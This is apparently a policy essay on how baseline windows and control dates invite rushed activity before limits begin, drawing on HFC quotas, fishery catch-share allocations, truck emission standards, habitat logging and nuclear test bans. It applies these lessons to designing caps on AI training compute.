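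Factory expansion is weaker evidence than the sales below cost. Sanmei's representative said China had allowed no new HFC capacity since 2022, so companies had reason to build before then even if past output had not affected their quotas. The restriction was a government circular on five HFCs, which carried less weight than a formal regulation, according to an expert interviewed for the Inside Climate News article *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*.

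It is also uncertain how much extra China produced in total. Its production baseline is 1.852 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about 16% above the 2019 output of 1.6 billion tonnes that Hu (2023) gives in *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*. But the baseline includes 65% of the HCFC baseline as well as average HFC output in the window. China's HCFC quotas when its freeze began in 2013 suggest that HCFC-22 alone contributes about 0.36 billion tonnes, which would put average HFC output in the window below 1.5 billion tonnes, slightly less than in 2019.

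This estimate is rough, and Hu's figure may cover a different set of chemicals. Still, it suggests that much of the rush was competition for shares of a market that the pandemic had weakened. This resembles the model by Sartzetakis and colleagues, in which polluters spend part of the value of their future permits on competing for them. Output was probably higher than it would have been without the quotas, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

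Whatever the cause, the resulting national limits are loose. China consumed 769 million tonnes in 2023, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, about 15% below its baseline of 904 million. Developing countries together consumed 20% less in 2024 than their combined baselines. The true gap is wider, since the consumption total includes Group 2 countries, which have no baselines yet. A gap like this doesn't prove inflation, because developed countries, whose baseline years were already past when the amendment was agreed, were also well below their limits in 2024.

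Prices rose despite China's loose national limit, probably because the ministry at first held back much of the HCFC part of the baseline for fear of adding to the glut. Companies could make only as much of each HFC as their quotas allowed.

### When the window falls in bad years

The pandemic also made some baselines too low by reducing use in 2020 or 2021. Even without a slump, a freeze at a three-year average is strict for a growing country. With growth of 10% a year, use in 2024 would be about a third above the average for 2020–22, so the HCFC addition would have to cover the difference. Refindustry's *47 countries are not likely to meet the HFC freeze in 2024* describes an analysis of 11 countries in Europe and Central Asia, 10 of which would have broken the freeze at that rate of growth.

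In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16*, governments agreed that a committee would not judge whether eight countries had complied until their figures for 2026 were available. The countries are Botswana, Cuba, Mauritius, Mongolia, Moldova, Rwanda, Saint Lucia and Turkmenistan. All eight had consumed less HFCs in 2020–22 than in 2018–19 and expected to exceed their baselines in 2024.

Five of the eight countries had reported their 2025 consumption by late August 2026. Of those five, only Mongolia was above its baseline, by 19%, while Turkmenistan was 81% below. The reprieve may therefore have been more generous than necessary, though it left the baselines unchanged. Comparing the baseline window with the years just before it is a sensible test, and a regulator could also use it to look for suspiciously high figures.

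### The window that closes in December 2026

Group 2's window ends on December 31, 2026, so its members can still affect their baselines for a few more weeks. The Secretariat's latest data include 2025 HFC consumption for five of the ten:

| Country | HFC consumption in 2025 (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Per person (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 30.1 | 880 |
| Pakistan | 12.5 | 49 |
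| Kuwait | 3.8 | 760 |
| Bahrain | 2.0 | 1,242 |
| Oman | 1.8 | 338 |

One year's figures can't show whether these countries are inflating their baselines. Countries also don't have to report their 2026 consumption until the end of September 2027, nine months after the baseline window closes. If a country doubled its imports in December 2026, other governments might not find out until it was too late to stop it.

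In the table, Bahrain uses about 25 times as much per person as Pakistan, and its baseline will preserve much of that difference. A later window gives poor countries more time to catch up, but heavy users can also expand during that time.

### Adding factories that were still under construction

The original Protocol included a narrower way to take future growth into account. Under Article 2(6) of the *Montreal Protocol*, a developed country could add the output of an unfinished factory to its 1986 production. The factory had to meet all of these conditions:

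- The country had started building it, or signed a contract for it, before September 16, 1987, the day governments adopted the treaty.
- National legislation had provided for it before January 1, 1987.
- The country completed it by the end of 1990.
- Its output did not raise the country's annual consumption above 0.5 kg per person.

The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan ran until the end of 1990. It let a country keep investments it had already committed to, without giving anyone a reason to start new ones. When the treaty opened for signature, it was too late to sign a construction contract that would count, and the legislative deadline had passed more than eight months earlier.

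The two later conditions limited how much a country could gain. It could not finish the factory years late and still claim the output, and the per-person limit stopped it from using one large project to justify a very high baseline. The clause did give countries a reason to finish qualifying factories they might otherwise have abandoned, but that is a much smaller problem than three years of open competition for quotas.

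An AI agreement could treat data centres in the same way. A country might add a set amount of compute to its baseline for each site that had a signed construction contract and a power connection before the date of the agreement, if it completed the site by a deadline. Construction contracts are easier to date than plans for future training. However, a developer could still fill a qualifying building with more chips than it first planned, so the agreement would need to specify the amount of compute allowed for each site as well as the site itself.

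### Why governments choose future windows

Fairness was a strong reason for giving developing countries later baseline years. They used few CFCs in 1986, and a baseline from that year would have held them to a low level because they had been poor. Even with the later window, their combined baseline for CFC consumption was only about an eighth of the developed countries'. It was about three-quarters of the developed countries' baseline for HCFCs, and is 2.4 times as large for HFCs, even without Group 2. Economic growth explains much of this change, but that growth counted toward developing countries' baselines only because their windows came later.

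Missing records were another reason to set the baseline in future years. A country that has never counted its imports of a chemical can't easily reconstruct the figures, but a future baseline period gives it time to set up a reporting system. Azerbaijan ratified the Kigali Amendment in November 2025 and, as of August 2026, still owed the Secretariat its HFC figures for 2011 to 2013.

A future window doesn't guarantee good data, however. Mali originally reported average HFC consumption of about 80,000 tonnes for 2020–22 and now wants to raise that to almost 1.2 million. It consumed about 1.6 million tonnes in 2025, four times its present baseline. The committee is still considering the request. Mali may well have undercounted at first, but its correction is harder to believe because it would gain from a higher baseline.

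The last reason is that governments had to consent to join the treaty, and a rule that kept poor countries at low levels might have kept many of them out. A limit with somewhat inflated baselines can reduce total use more than a strict limit that covers only half the world. This justifies giving late developers more room, but that room doesn't have to depend on what they do in a future baseline period.

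Negotiators could have set each developing country's baseline by multiplying its past use by an agreed growth factor. At 10% a year, for example, use in 2014 would have grown by 95% by 2021, the middle year of the Group 1 window. A country's baseline would then have been 1.95 times its 2014 use, plus the HCFC part, and extra production in 2020 would not have raised it. However, governments would have had to agree on a growth forecast, and every country would have argued for a high one, since growth of 15% a year would have given a factor of 2.66. Arguing over the forecast would have been less wasteful than three years of unwanted production, but it could have prevented a deal.

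The Protocol limits future baselines in one way. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* sets a developing country's production baseline for CFCs and halons at its 1995–97 average or 0.3 kg per person, whichever is lower. A country below 0.3 kg per person therefore had the full incentive to produce more during those years, but only until it reached that level.

### An agreement between countries at different stages of AI development

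The application to AI here is an inference from the chemical treaties. Suppose a leading country uses 100 units of capabilities compute, a country that started later uses 10, and they agree to cap growth at 50% a year. If both baselines come from past use, the leader may use 337.5 units after three years and the follower 33.75. Neither can inflate its baseline, but the follower has little reason to sign, since the agreement would keep its limit at a tenth of the leader's.

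Now suppose that the leader's baseline still comes from the past, while the follower has no limit for three years and its use in the third year becomes its baseline. The outcome depends on how fast it grows:

| Follower's growth before its cap | Follower's baseline after three years | Leader's allowance in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year, the upper rate for HFCs in 2016 | 15 | 337.5 |
| Doubling every year | 80 | 337.5 |
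| Fourfold every year, the recent rate for the largest AI training runs | 640 | 337.5 |

In the last case, the follower overtakes the leader without trying to inflate its baseline. A follower short of chips could not grow that fast, but the leader would have to take the possibility seriously. A delay that is a modest concession for refrigerants could put the follower ahead in AI. The extra activity may also do more lasting harm, because a country keeps any powerful model it trains during the window, whatever baseline it receives.

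A maximum like the Protocol's 0.3 kg per person would limit this risk. The agreement could, for instance, set the follower's maximum baseline at half the leader's allowance at that time, or about 169 units. The leader would then know in advance how high the follower's baseline could be. But a follower that expected to reach only 80 units would still gain from every extra unit it used, up to that maximum.

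Writing the follower's baseline into the agreement as a fixed number would remove that incentive. The two countries might settle on 60 units, which would give the follower room to grow sixfold, and its actual use before the cap would not affect its later allowances. It could still rush to train models before the cap began, but doing so would not also raise its baseline. This seems the best of the three options if the countries can agree on a number. They would have to negotiate it without reliable records of capabilities compute, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

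If governments can't agree and so choose a future window, each can still protect its own companies from the race that Chinese refrigerant makers went through. It could announce before the window opens that it will not divide the national allowance according to companies' output during those years. Companies would then have no reason of their own to run extra training to win a larger quota. The government would still have a reason to want the extra training, and it could pay companies to do it.

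## Setting a cut-off date: how fishers built catch history before quotas

China's refrigerant makers could compete for quota because the years that would count towards it had not yet ended. Fishery regulators in the United States try to prevent this kind of competition by announcing a control date, after which new activity might not count towards later allocations. The results have been mixed, partly because fishers have had good reason to doubt that regulators would stick to the dates.

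An individual fishing quota is a permit to catch a percentage of a fishery's total allowable catch, under the statute at issue in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Someone with 2% of a 10,000-tonne limit may land 200 tonnes at any time in the season. Without such quotas, regulators often set one limit for the whole fleet and closed the season when the boats reached it, so everyone raced to catch fish before the closure.

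Regulators usually give out the first quota shares free, in proportion to past landings. Because the shares can last indefinitely, a tonne landed in a qualifying year can keep earning money long after the owner sells the fish. A trip that loses money can therefore be a good investment, and so can an unprofitable training run during a baseline window, for the same reason. Fishing to build a catch record is called speculative fishing.

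Suppose ten boats land 10 tonnes each, which would give each a 10% share of the quota. If one boat lands 15 tonnes, its share rises to 14.3% and the others fall to 9.5% each. If all ten land 15 tonnes, each still gets 10%, but together they have paid to catch an extra 50 tonnes. The rush doesn't loosen the later limit, because regulators set the total catch separately. Under a growth cap with firm-specific baselines, however, if ten developers each raised their baselines by half, the total compute allowed would also rise by half.

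### How Alaska's cut-off date kept moving

Halibut fishers in Alaska waited 16 years from the first cut-off date to the first quotas. *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997) recounts that history. Pautzke and Oliver were the two senior staff members of the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, one of eight regional councils that draft the rules for fishing in federal waters.

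In November 1978, the Council added a cut-off date to its halibut plan, so that fishing after the end of that year would earn no credit under any later scheme to limit entry. It dropped the plan in 1979. In 1982, it announced that only people who had fished in 1981 or before could fish that year, but it didn't get the legal authority in time. In 1983, it voted for a three-year ban on new entrants, which would have let in anyone who had landed halibut between 1978 and 1982. The White House budget office objected to the ban, though it acknowledged that speculators had been entering the fishery since 1978 because limits were under discussion. The Council gave up in 1985, and nobody used the term "limited entry" at its public meetings for two years.

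The halibut quotas that began in 1995 were based on landings from 1984 to 1990. Those years all came after the three earlier cut-off dates, so anyone who had believed the Council and stayed out of the fishery received no share.

Pautzke and Oliver think an immediate ban without warning would have worked best, but federal law requires long analysis and public consultation. During that time, they write, "effort pours in". Policymakers are reluctant to use retroactive dates, and government lawyers doubt their legality, so the cut-off tends to be moved later, to the date of the final decision.

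This testimony comes from managers who had an interest in explaining why they hadn't acted sooner. The fleet figures are consistent with it but don't prove it. The number of halibut vessel owners rose from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990, but nobody knows how many joined to build a catch record. Sablefish, which got quotas under the same programme, had 244 vessel owners in 1985 and 706 in 1988. But the sablefish fleet grew rapidly from 1983 to 1987, mostly before the Council considered limiting it, and foreign boats were leaving the fishery at the time, so newly available fish probably explain much of that growth.

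### The Atlantic clam fisheries

The best measurements come from the other side of the country, off the mid-Atlantic coast. *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), by the economist Sylvia Brandt, compares the fisheries there for surf clams and ocean quahogs, which used similar equipment and both switched to tradable quotas in 1990. During the negotiations, from 1985 to 1989, the industry expected quotas only for surf clams and knew that past catches would help determine the shares. The quahog fishery therefore gives some idea of what would have happened in the surf clam fishery if nobody had expected quotas.

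The government had stopped issuing new licences in 1979, but some owners brought idle licensed boats back into use. The median number of active surf clam boats rose from 119 in 1980–84 to 138 in 1985–89, with a peak of 144 in 1986. After 1990, when owners could sell a quota separately from its boat, the median fell to 56.

Brandt also calculated each fishery's total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined:

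| Change in average productivity | Surf clams | Ocean quahogs |
|---|---|---|
| From 1980–84 to the negotiations (1985–89) | −5.5% | −1.2% |
| From the negotiations to the quota years (1990–95) | +8.9% | +3.7% |
| From 1980–84 to the quota years | +2.8% | +2.4% |

If surf clams would otherwise have followed quahogs, the expectation of quotas lowered the fishery's productivity by about 4 percentage points. The catch hardly changed, so most of the waste was in extra boats sharing roughly the same number of clams. Brandt warns that anyone who simply compared the years just before and after 1990 would credit quotas with the whole 8.9% gain, when much of it came from the end of the rush. Evaluators of an AI growth cap could make the same mistake if they compared the cap's first year with the year before.

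The 4-point estimate is rough because it comes from only two fisheries. Within the first period, the standard deviation of surf clam productivity was about three times the size of the later fall. Regulators also cut the time each boat could fish for surf clams by 88% between 1983 and 1986, which gave owners a reason to use more boats whether or not quotas were coming. Brandt attributes the return of the idle boats to the catch-history rule, which is plausible, but the time limits may explain part of it. The figures don't show how much money any owner lost on the extra fishing.

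### The legal force of a control date

A regional council chooses the control date. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency that reviews the councils' plans, then publishes the date in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which announces that a rule may be coming.

Such a notice commits the regulator to very little. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024) lists June 23, 2014 as a date that "may be used as a reference for allocation decisions" for boats that catch swordfish and thresher sharks with drift gillnets. The same council's *Control date* goes a little further for another group of boats, describing fishing after September 13, 2006 as unlikely to count. In a notice about charter boats in Hawaii, NMFS said that the control date committed neither the agency nor the council to any particular rules.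 For Jonah crab, NMFS kept the right to choose another date, to use none at all or to take no further action. It also advised fishers to keep records of their participation, which might be valuable later.

This caution makes sense because a council can't promise the result of a consultation it hasn't held, and the law requires it to consider "present participation" when it limits access to a fishery. People who arrived after the control date invest more as the years pass, and their case for being counted gets stronger.

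A control date reduces speculation only to the extent that people believe the regulator will stick to it. In the earlier example, a developer that saw a 50% chance of a growth cap based on its current use expected to gain 1.5*v* from each extra unit, where *v* is the value of one unit of allowance. If a control date had already passed and the developer thought there was an 80% chance that the regulator would stick to it, the expected gain would drop to 0.3*v*, which could still make some extra training worthwhile.

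NMFS made a similar point when it defended a control date in 2010. It argued that if a council kept announcing dates and then abandoning them, fishers would treat each new announcement as a signal to fish harder. Moving the date would also reward people who had ignored the warning and disadvantage those who had heeded it.

### Two programmes with old windows

The date that NMFS was defending came from the Pacific groundfish trawl programme, which covers the coasts of Washington, Oregon and California. The dispute was about Pacific whiting, one of more than 90 species in the groundfish fishery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2013) gives the qualifying years for whiting, which are compared here with Alaska's:

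| | Alaska halibut and sablefish | Pacific whiting |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying years | Best five of 1984–90 for halibut, best five of 1985–90 for sablefish | 1994–2003 for fishing boats, 1998–2004 for processors on shore |
| How the window closed | The Council adopted the formula in December 1991, after the last qualifying year | Control date of November 6, 2003, published in January 2004 |
| Final rule | November 1993 | October 2010 |
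| Start | January 1995 | January 2011 |
| Gap between window and start | 4 years | 7 years for boats, 6 for processors |

Under Alaska's formula, an owner or leaseholder could qualify for a share with one landing in 1988, 1989 or 1990. But the formula spread catch over five years, so someone who had fished in only one of the counted years, such as a last-minute entrant, received about 20% of that year's catch. The Council's staff expected about 5,484 halibut vessel owners to receive shares, 41% more than had fished in the busiest year.

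In both programmes, the window closed before the final rule, so nobody could add to their record while officials worked out the details. But fishing continued, and by the time the quotas began, the records no longer matched who was fishing.

The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, a state agency, found that people who later received shares caught about 82% of the halibut from 1991 to 1994, so the old window still covered most of the fishery. But 2,452 fishing operations, each a particular pairing of a permit holder and a vessel owner, got no share in at least one area where they had fished. In one part of the Bering Sea, share recipients had caught only 35% of the fish. For sablefish, recipients had caught about 73%, and 1,306 operations were left out in at least one area. These figures are estimates, since the commission had to match names across several databases and may have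 misclassified some operations.

First-time halibut permit holders became steadily rarer between 1991 and 1994, but this is weak evidence that the cut-off discouraged entry. People may have stayed out because they knew it was too late to qualify. However, the Commission counted anyone with no landing since 1983 as a first-timer, and a group defined that way tends to shrink over time regardless.

Some of the fishers left out sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), the plaintiffs pointed out that someone who last fished in 1988 could receive a share, while someone who fished only from 1991 to 1993 would have to buy one. One plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but had missed the three qualifying years. Crew members who owned no boat received no shares, however long they had fished.

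The government also caused part of the delay, taking 379 days over a stage that the law said should take 110. The court called the case "troubling and difficult" and said the gap had "pushed the limits of reasonableness". It upheld the rule anyway, because counting catches from the years of debate would have encouraged the overfishing and overinvestment that the programme was meant to stop.

### Pacific Dawn's objection

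Pacific Dawn, a fishing company, and Jessie's Ilwaco Fish Company, a processor, had handled much more whiting just before 2010 than in the years that counted. They argued that using those earlier years gave valuable rights to people who had left the fishery and made active companies pay to get them back. According to their figures, 34 permit holders who no longer took part had received shares, almost 20% of all recipients. Courthouse News quotes Pacific Dawn calling this a "windfall" for companies that had "abandoned" the fishery in 2003.

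NMFS replied that most of the 34 weren't inactive. Some owners had fished for whiting in more recent years, some had worked in other fisheries or other sectors of the whiting fishery, and some held their permits as an investment. It put the truly inactive permits at 1.5%. The agency also wanted to spread quota among more owners and ports and to protect the credibility of future control dates. The Environmental Defense Fund, a conservation group, sided with the government in court, and Jud (2013) welcomed the result on its behalf in *A new dawn for Pacific whiting fishery*.

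I find the 1.5% figure unconvincing as a measure of how many recipients had moved on, because owners who hold a permit purely as an investment or have switched to another fishery aren't current whiting fishers. But the 20% figure is also weak, because it counts permit holders rather than fish. If the 34 had small catch histories, they received much less than a fifth of the quota.

The companies and their allies won the first lawsuit in 2011, when a district court ruled that NMFS hadn't adequately explained why some records ended in 2003 and others in 2004. The court left the quotas in place and told the agency to reconsider. The Pacific Fishery Management Council considered periods ending in 2007 and 2010, heard more than seven hours of public testimony, and recommended keeping the original dates. NMFS agreed in March 2013. According to the council, a second lawsuit followed a day later.

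The government won that case in 2013 and the appeal in 2016. The Ninth Circuit doubted that fishing in 2003 or 2004 could count as "present participation" in 2010. But the law only required NMFS to consider present participation, and the agency had done so and given good reasons for giving other factors more weight. The judges decided whether the choice was reasonable, not whether 2003 was the best year to stop.

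It is also unclear how well the control date worked. Pacific Dawn expanded after 2003 despite the warning, perhaps betting that the Council would change its mind, or perhaps just because the fishing was profitable.

An old qualifying window does less harm when quota can be traded. NMFS expected quota to move to the ports where it earned the most, so a bad allocation would mainly affect who got the money. If AI allowances weren't tradable, a developer that had stopped training large models could hold permission it didn't need while a growing rival went without.

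### Best years, averages and equal shares

Despite these problems, regulators nearly always use catch history to allocate quotas. Lynham (2013), in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, reviewed 158 large fisheries that had adopted tradable quotas by 2004. Past catch was the only basis for allocation in 54% of them and at least part of the basis in 91%, though the paper's country totals add up to 154 fisheries, which would be 97%. Only 6% relied on equal shares and 3% on auctions. Lynham explains that regulators need support from the people already fishing and want to recognise their investments.

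The formulas differ in how they treat a good or bad year. Iceland generally averaged a vessel's share of the catch over the three years before quotas began in 1984, and adjusted it upward for vessels that hadn't been operating normally. New Zealand let inshore fishers choose their best two years from 1982 to 1984. The wreckfish fishery in the south Atlantic divided half its quota according to catches from 1987 to 1990 and the other half equally.

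To see what these formulas would do for compute, imagine three developers. One is steady, one grows fourfold a year, and one loses a year to a failed data centre. The last column divides a fixed total of 170 units equally:

| Developer | Use in the three years | Average | Best two years | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 56.7 |
| Growing | 10, 40, 160 | 70 | 100 | 56.7 |
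| Interrupted | 60, 0, 60 | 40 | 60 | 56.7 |
| Gain from 30 extra units in the last year | | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The best-years formula protects a developer whose work was interrupted. Alaska's Council had a similar aim when it let people qualify with a landing in any one of three years, since a sunken boat, illness or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill might have kept someone from fishing in a particular year. But the formula also favours growing developers, because it ignores the year when they were smallest. Dropping the worst year also makes extra use in a good year count for more, since it is divided by two instead of three. This extra incentive matters only if the window is still open, in which case an average with an exception for documented accidents would be safer.

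Equal shares remove the reason to use more, but they give people a reason to become eligible, so a fishing company might revive an old boat and an AI company might split itself in two. None of the 11 equal-share allocations in Lynham's database was later revised, whereas about 41% of those that used catch history were. Equal shares may not satisfy AI developers as well, because fisheries mostly chose them where boats already had similar catches, and AI developers differ enormously in size.

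### Writing a control date for compute

AI grows faster than any fishery, so a control date for compute would need to be more precise than the ones in fishing notices, and a regulator would have to use it sooner.

The date should already be in the past when the regulator announces it. The Pacific Council's date was two months old when NMFS published it, so fishing done in response to the notice would not count. Brandt recommends setting the date even earlier, before negotiations begin. For AI, that would probably mean using figures from before September 2026, when Amodei publicly called for pacing. Later use is more likely to include activity meant to raise a future baseline. The regulator should also announce the start of the window and the formula, or developers will keep lobbying over which past years should count.

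The announcement also has to define what it measures. It could count GPU-hours of capabilities compute or operations in training runs, but it should count compute used by the cut-off date, not chips on order. If the measure is left open, developers can still reclassify their past compute use.

The rule must also make clear whom the date covers. Shore processors didn't know until 2005 that the whiting control date might apply to them. This was one reason they got a later cut-off, and it helped cause the first lawsuit. A compute rule would have to cover subsidiaries, rented cloud capacity and companies that later merge. Compute history should belong to the company, not to a data centre or a set of chips. The clam programme attached rights to boats, and Brandt found that this gave owners a reason to keep inefficient boats working.

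A notice that reserves the right to change everything would be a poor model for AI, because a new regulator has no record of keeping its word. A legislature could write the dates into law instead. Congress did this for rockfish in the Gulf of Alaska in a 2004 spending act, which NMFS's *Fishery conservation and management* quotes. The act required regulators to recognise each vessel's best five years between 1996 and 2002. A later legislature could change such dates only by passing another law.

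The hardest problem is that compute figures from the control date become outdated. If a developer's compute grew fourfold a year, as the largest training runs have, it would use 16 times as much after two years and about 16,000 times as much after seven, the length of the whiting gap. A cap based on its compute use at the control date would force it to shut down almost everything. The regulator could multiply every developer's old figure by a common growth factor, as the Kigali negotiators could have done for HFCs. It could also let the control date expire if no cap became law within, for example, two years. But developers who had ignored the control date would then have a reason to delay the law until the date expired.

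A common growth factor wouldn't help a company founded after the control date, since its baseline would be zero. British Columbia's groundfish trawl programme, which began in 1997 but counted catches from 1986 to 1989, set aside 20% of the total catch for purposes such as regional development and the fair treatment of crews. An AI regulator could similarly set aside part of the total compute for new developers, as long as it didn't allocate that reserve based on their compute use since the control date.

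## Managing the time between announcement and start

A control date can stop late activity from earning larger allowances, but developers would still have a reason to hurry before any limit, even a flat ceiling, takes effect.

Suppose a ceiling of 100 units of compute a year begins in January, and a developer had planned to use 160 units that year. If the ceiling is announced in advance, the developer can use the extra 60 units before the end of December. That training would have happened later if there were no ceiling, but a ceiling imposed without warning would have prevented it. The announcement might also lead the developer to train a model it had never planned to train, just because it is about to lose the chance.

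When a rule only makes an activity more expensive, the months after it starts help show whether a spike beforehand was just people acting early. If it was, the slump that follows should be about as large as the spike. This test doesn't work for a ceiling, because activity falls after the start in any case.

### Trucks bought before the 2007 standards

In 2001, the EPA tightened emission standards for heavy diesel trucks, starting with model year 2007. The new standards cut permitted soot by 90% and nitrogen oxides by slightly more. The agency expected the equipment needed to comply to add $3,230 to the price of a truck at first, while industry analysts and manufacturers predicted $7,000 to $10,000. The standards didn't apply to trucks already on the road, so a buyer who ordered early avoided the extra cost for as long as the truck lasted.

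*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) compares monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015 with the sales predicted from economic output, oil prices, the season and the year. In the seven months before the standards, sales were about 4,450 trucks a month higher than predicted, almost a third of average monthly sales. In the seven months after, they were about 5,200 a month lower. The difference in size between the rise and the fall is not statistically significant, which is consistent with buyers only changing the timing of their purchases.

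The monthly figures are less certain than the general pattern. The increase drops to about 2,250 a month with a window of five months instead of seven, and rises to about 7,400 with a window of six. Oil prices also rose by 66% in 2007, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the standards.

Sources also disagree about the start date. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins put it in July 2007, but *To pre-buy or not*, a 2005 article in the trade magazine FleetOwner, put it in January. If January is right, most of the months they treat as "before" came after the change, and some of the extra sales may have been old-technology trucks that dealers had stockpiled. Their model also gives each year its own average, which would hide much of a rush spread across 2006.

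Other estimates differ widely. Industry analysts quoted in Truckinginfo's *2007 Truck Market* (2007) put early purchases at around 55,000 trucks. NADA, the US car and truck dealers' association, cites a survey that found 104,077 extra sales in 2005 and 2006 and 149,272 fewer afterward. Dealers have an interest in showing that emission rules disrupt their market. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around four sets of standards, including those of 2007, and found little support for early buying. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected that comparison because oil prices and the economy affect sales of cars and light trucks differently from sales of heavy vehicles.

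Some truck buyers very likely bought early. Work Truck's *New Emissions Rules Promise Disruption in Truck Sales* (2006) reported a record 43,100 orders in a single month, which experts attributed partly to buyers avoiding the new engines. But nobody seems to know the size of the rush to within a factor of two.

The evidence on other truck standards is also mixed. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier deadline in 2002. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong effect in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that 2007 was different because compliance cost more and truckers didn't trust the unfamiliar technology.

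### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner with suitable habitat can log freely until a protected species moves in. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner can legally keep it away by cutting the trees before they reach that age. An owner who rushes to log has no fixed deadline, because the restriction begins whenever the birds arrive and officials find them.

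In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) model an owner who cuts timber early if the chance of a restriction, multiplied by the profit it would take away, exceeds the cost of cutting too soon. A colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner with a 10% chance of losing $200,000 would therefore cut early if doing so cost less than $20,000.

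They tested this on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. Owners logged 385 of the plots. The estimated chance of logging a 50-year-old stand was 44.1% with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles. It was 50.9% with 171 colonies in that radius, which was typical of the area where the birds were most common. The result was statistically significant when they counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not when they counted colonies within 5.

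Having many nearby colonies rather than few also lowered the average age at logging by about three years. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. For instance, the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

Most of these trees would have been cut eventually, but cutting them early did lasting harm. Owners who grew pines only for timber would normally cut them after 30 to 35 years, so hurrying cost them little. Others had kept old pines for hunting or scenery, and such habitat takes decades to grow back. Lueck and Michael estimate that early logging removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of potential habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

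Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (2004) also found more logging near known or suspected woodpecker habitat. But a follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in the 1990s. By then, the government had proposed halving the land an owner must protect for each colony, and from 1995 it promised no further restrictions to owners who protected the birds they already had. Owners may have stopped hurrying because they had less to lose, though the study doesn't isolate that cause.

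The 2003 paper also describes a rush after an ordinary announcement. In 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. According to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite, landowners then developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual area in a few months.

### Nuclear tests before a limit

Nuclear tests are the closest parallel to large training runs, because a laboratory that expects a limit on size has a reason to run its biggest tests first. There is little evidence of such a rush before the moratorium that began in 1958. NNSS, which runs the Nevada test site, describes Operation Hardtack II as the last American series before testing stopped. The series was meant to evaluate the yield and efficiency of new devices, which the laboratories would have wanted to do in any year.

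The motive is much clearer for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, but only from March 31, 1976. Ernest Graves, a general involved in the American weapons programme, says in the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves* that he and his colleagues insisted on an 18-month delay so that they could finish programmes that needed high-yield tests. He says they also won extra money for this work and tripled the limit first proposed.

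Documents from the time support his account. According to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted in June 1974 for the treaty to start no earlier than July 1976. They opposed any moratorium before then and wanted temporary permission for five tests a year above the limit. President Nixon required that the treaty start no earlier than January 1, 1976, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*.

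The Soviet side also proposed January 1, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of talks between Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Kissinger called that impossible and asked for April 15, and they settled on March 31. Soviet negotiators may have been willing to start earlier because they had less left to test. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had told Kissinger in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* that the Soviets had probably already tested the warheads for their new missiles. They also wrote that Britain would want to finish testing a new warhead before the ban started, which would take about two years, or less than one if rushed.

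The United States used the time for large tests. Fredsakademiet's *Operation Anvil 1975-1976*, a Danish list of the last series before the deadline, includes at least three tests between October 1975 and January 1976 with yields of 200 kilotons to a megaton. Graves's account suggests that the military wanted these tests anyway and carried them out sooner, but it doesn't establish whether the extra money also paid for tests that otherwise would never have taken place.

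The rush could have been larger if the treaty had come a decade earlier. *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) argues that missiles with several warheads had greatly reduced the need for extremely high-yield tests. Governments may find it easiest to agree on a limit after they have finished most of the work it would stop.

### The weak response before the Acid Rain Program

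In November 1990, a US law created the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let their owners trade emission allowances. From January 1995, it applied to 263 of the dirtiest generating units. In theory, mine owners who expected to sell less coal after 1995 should have sold more before then, which would have lowered prices and raised pollution. Economists call this a green paradox.

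*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the theory on monthly coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. Coal on the spot market, where plants buy without long-term contracts, was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in the three years before. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. The study has no comparison group for the general fall in prices, so the law may not have caused all of it.

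Whatever made coal cheaper, the plants that the cap would cover first did not generally increase their coal use relative to other plants in the same states. But covered plants that bought over 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their fuel use by about 14% relative to the other covered plants. The covered plants also started buying cleaner spot coal in 1991, four years before they had to. This shift was strongest in states where plants needed a regulator's approval for their compliance plans.

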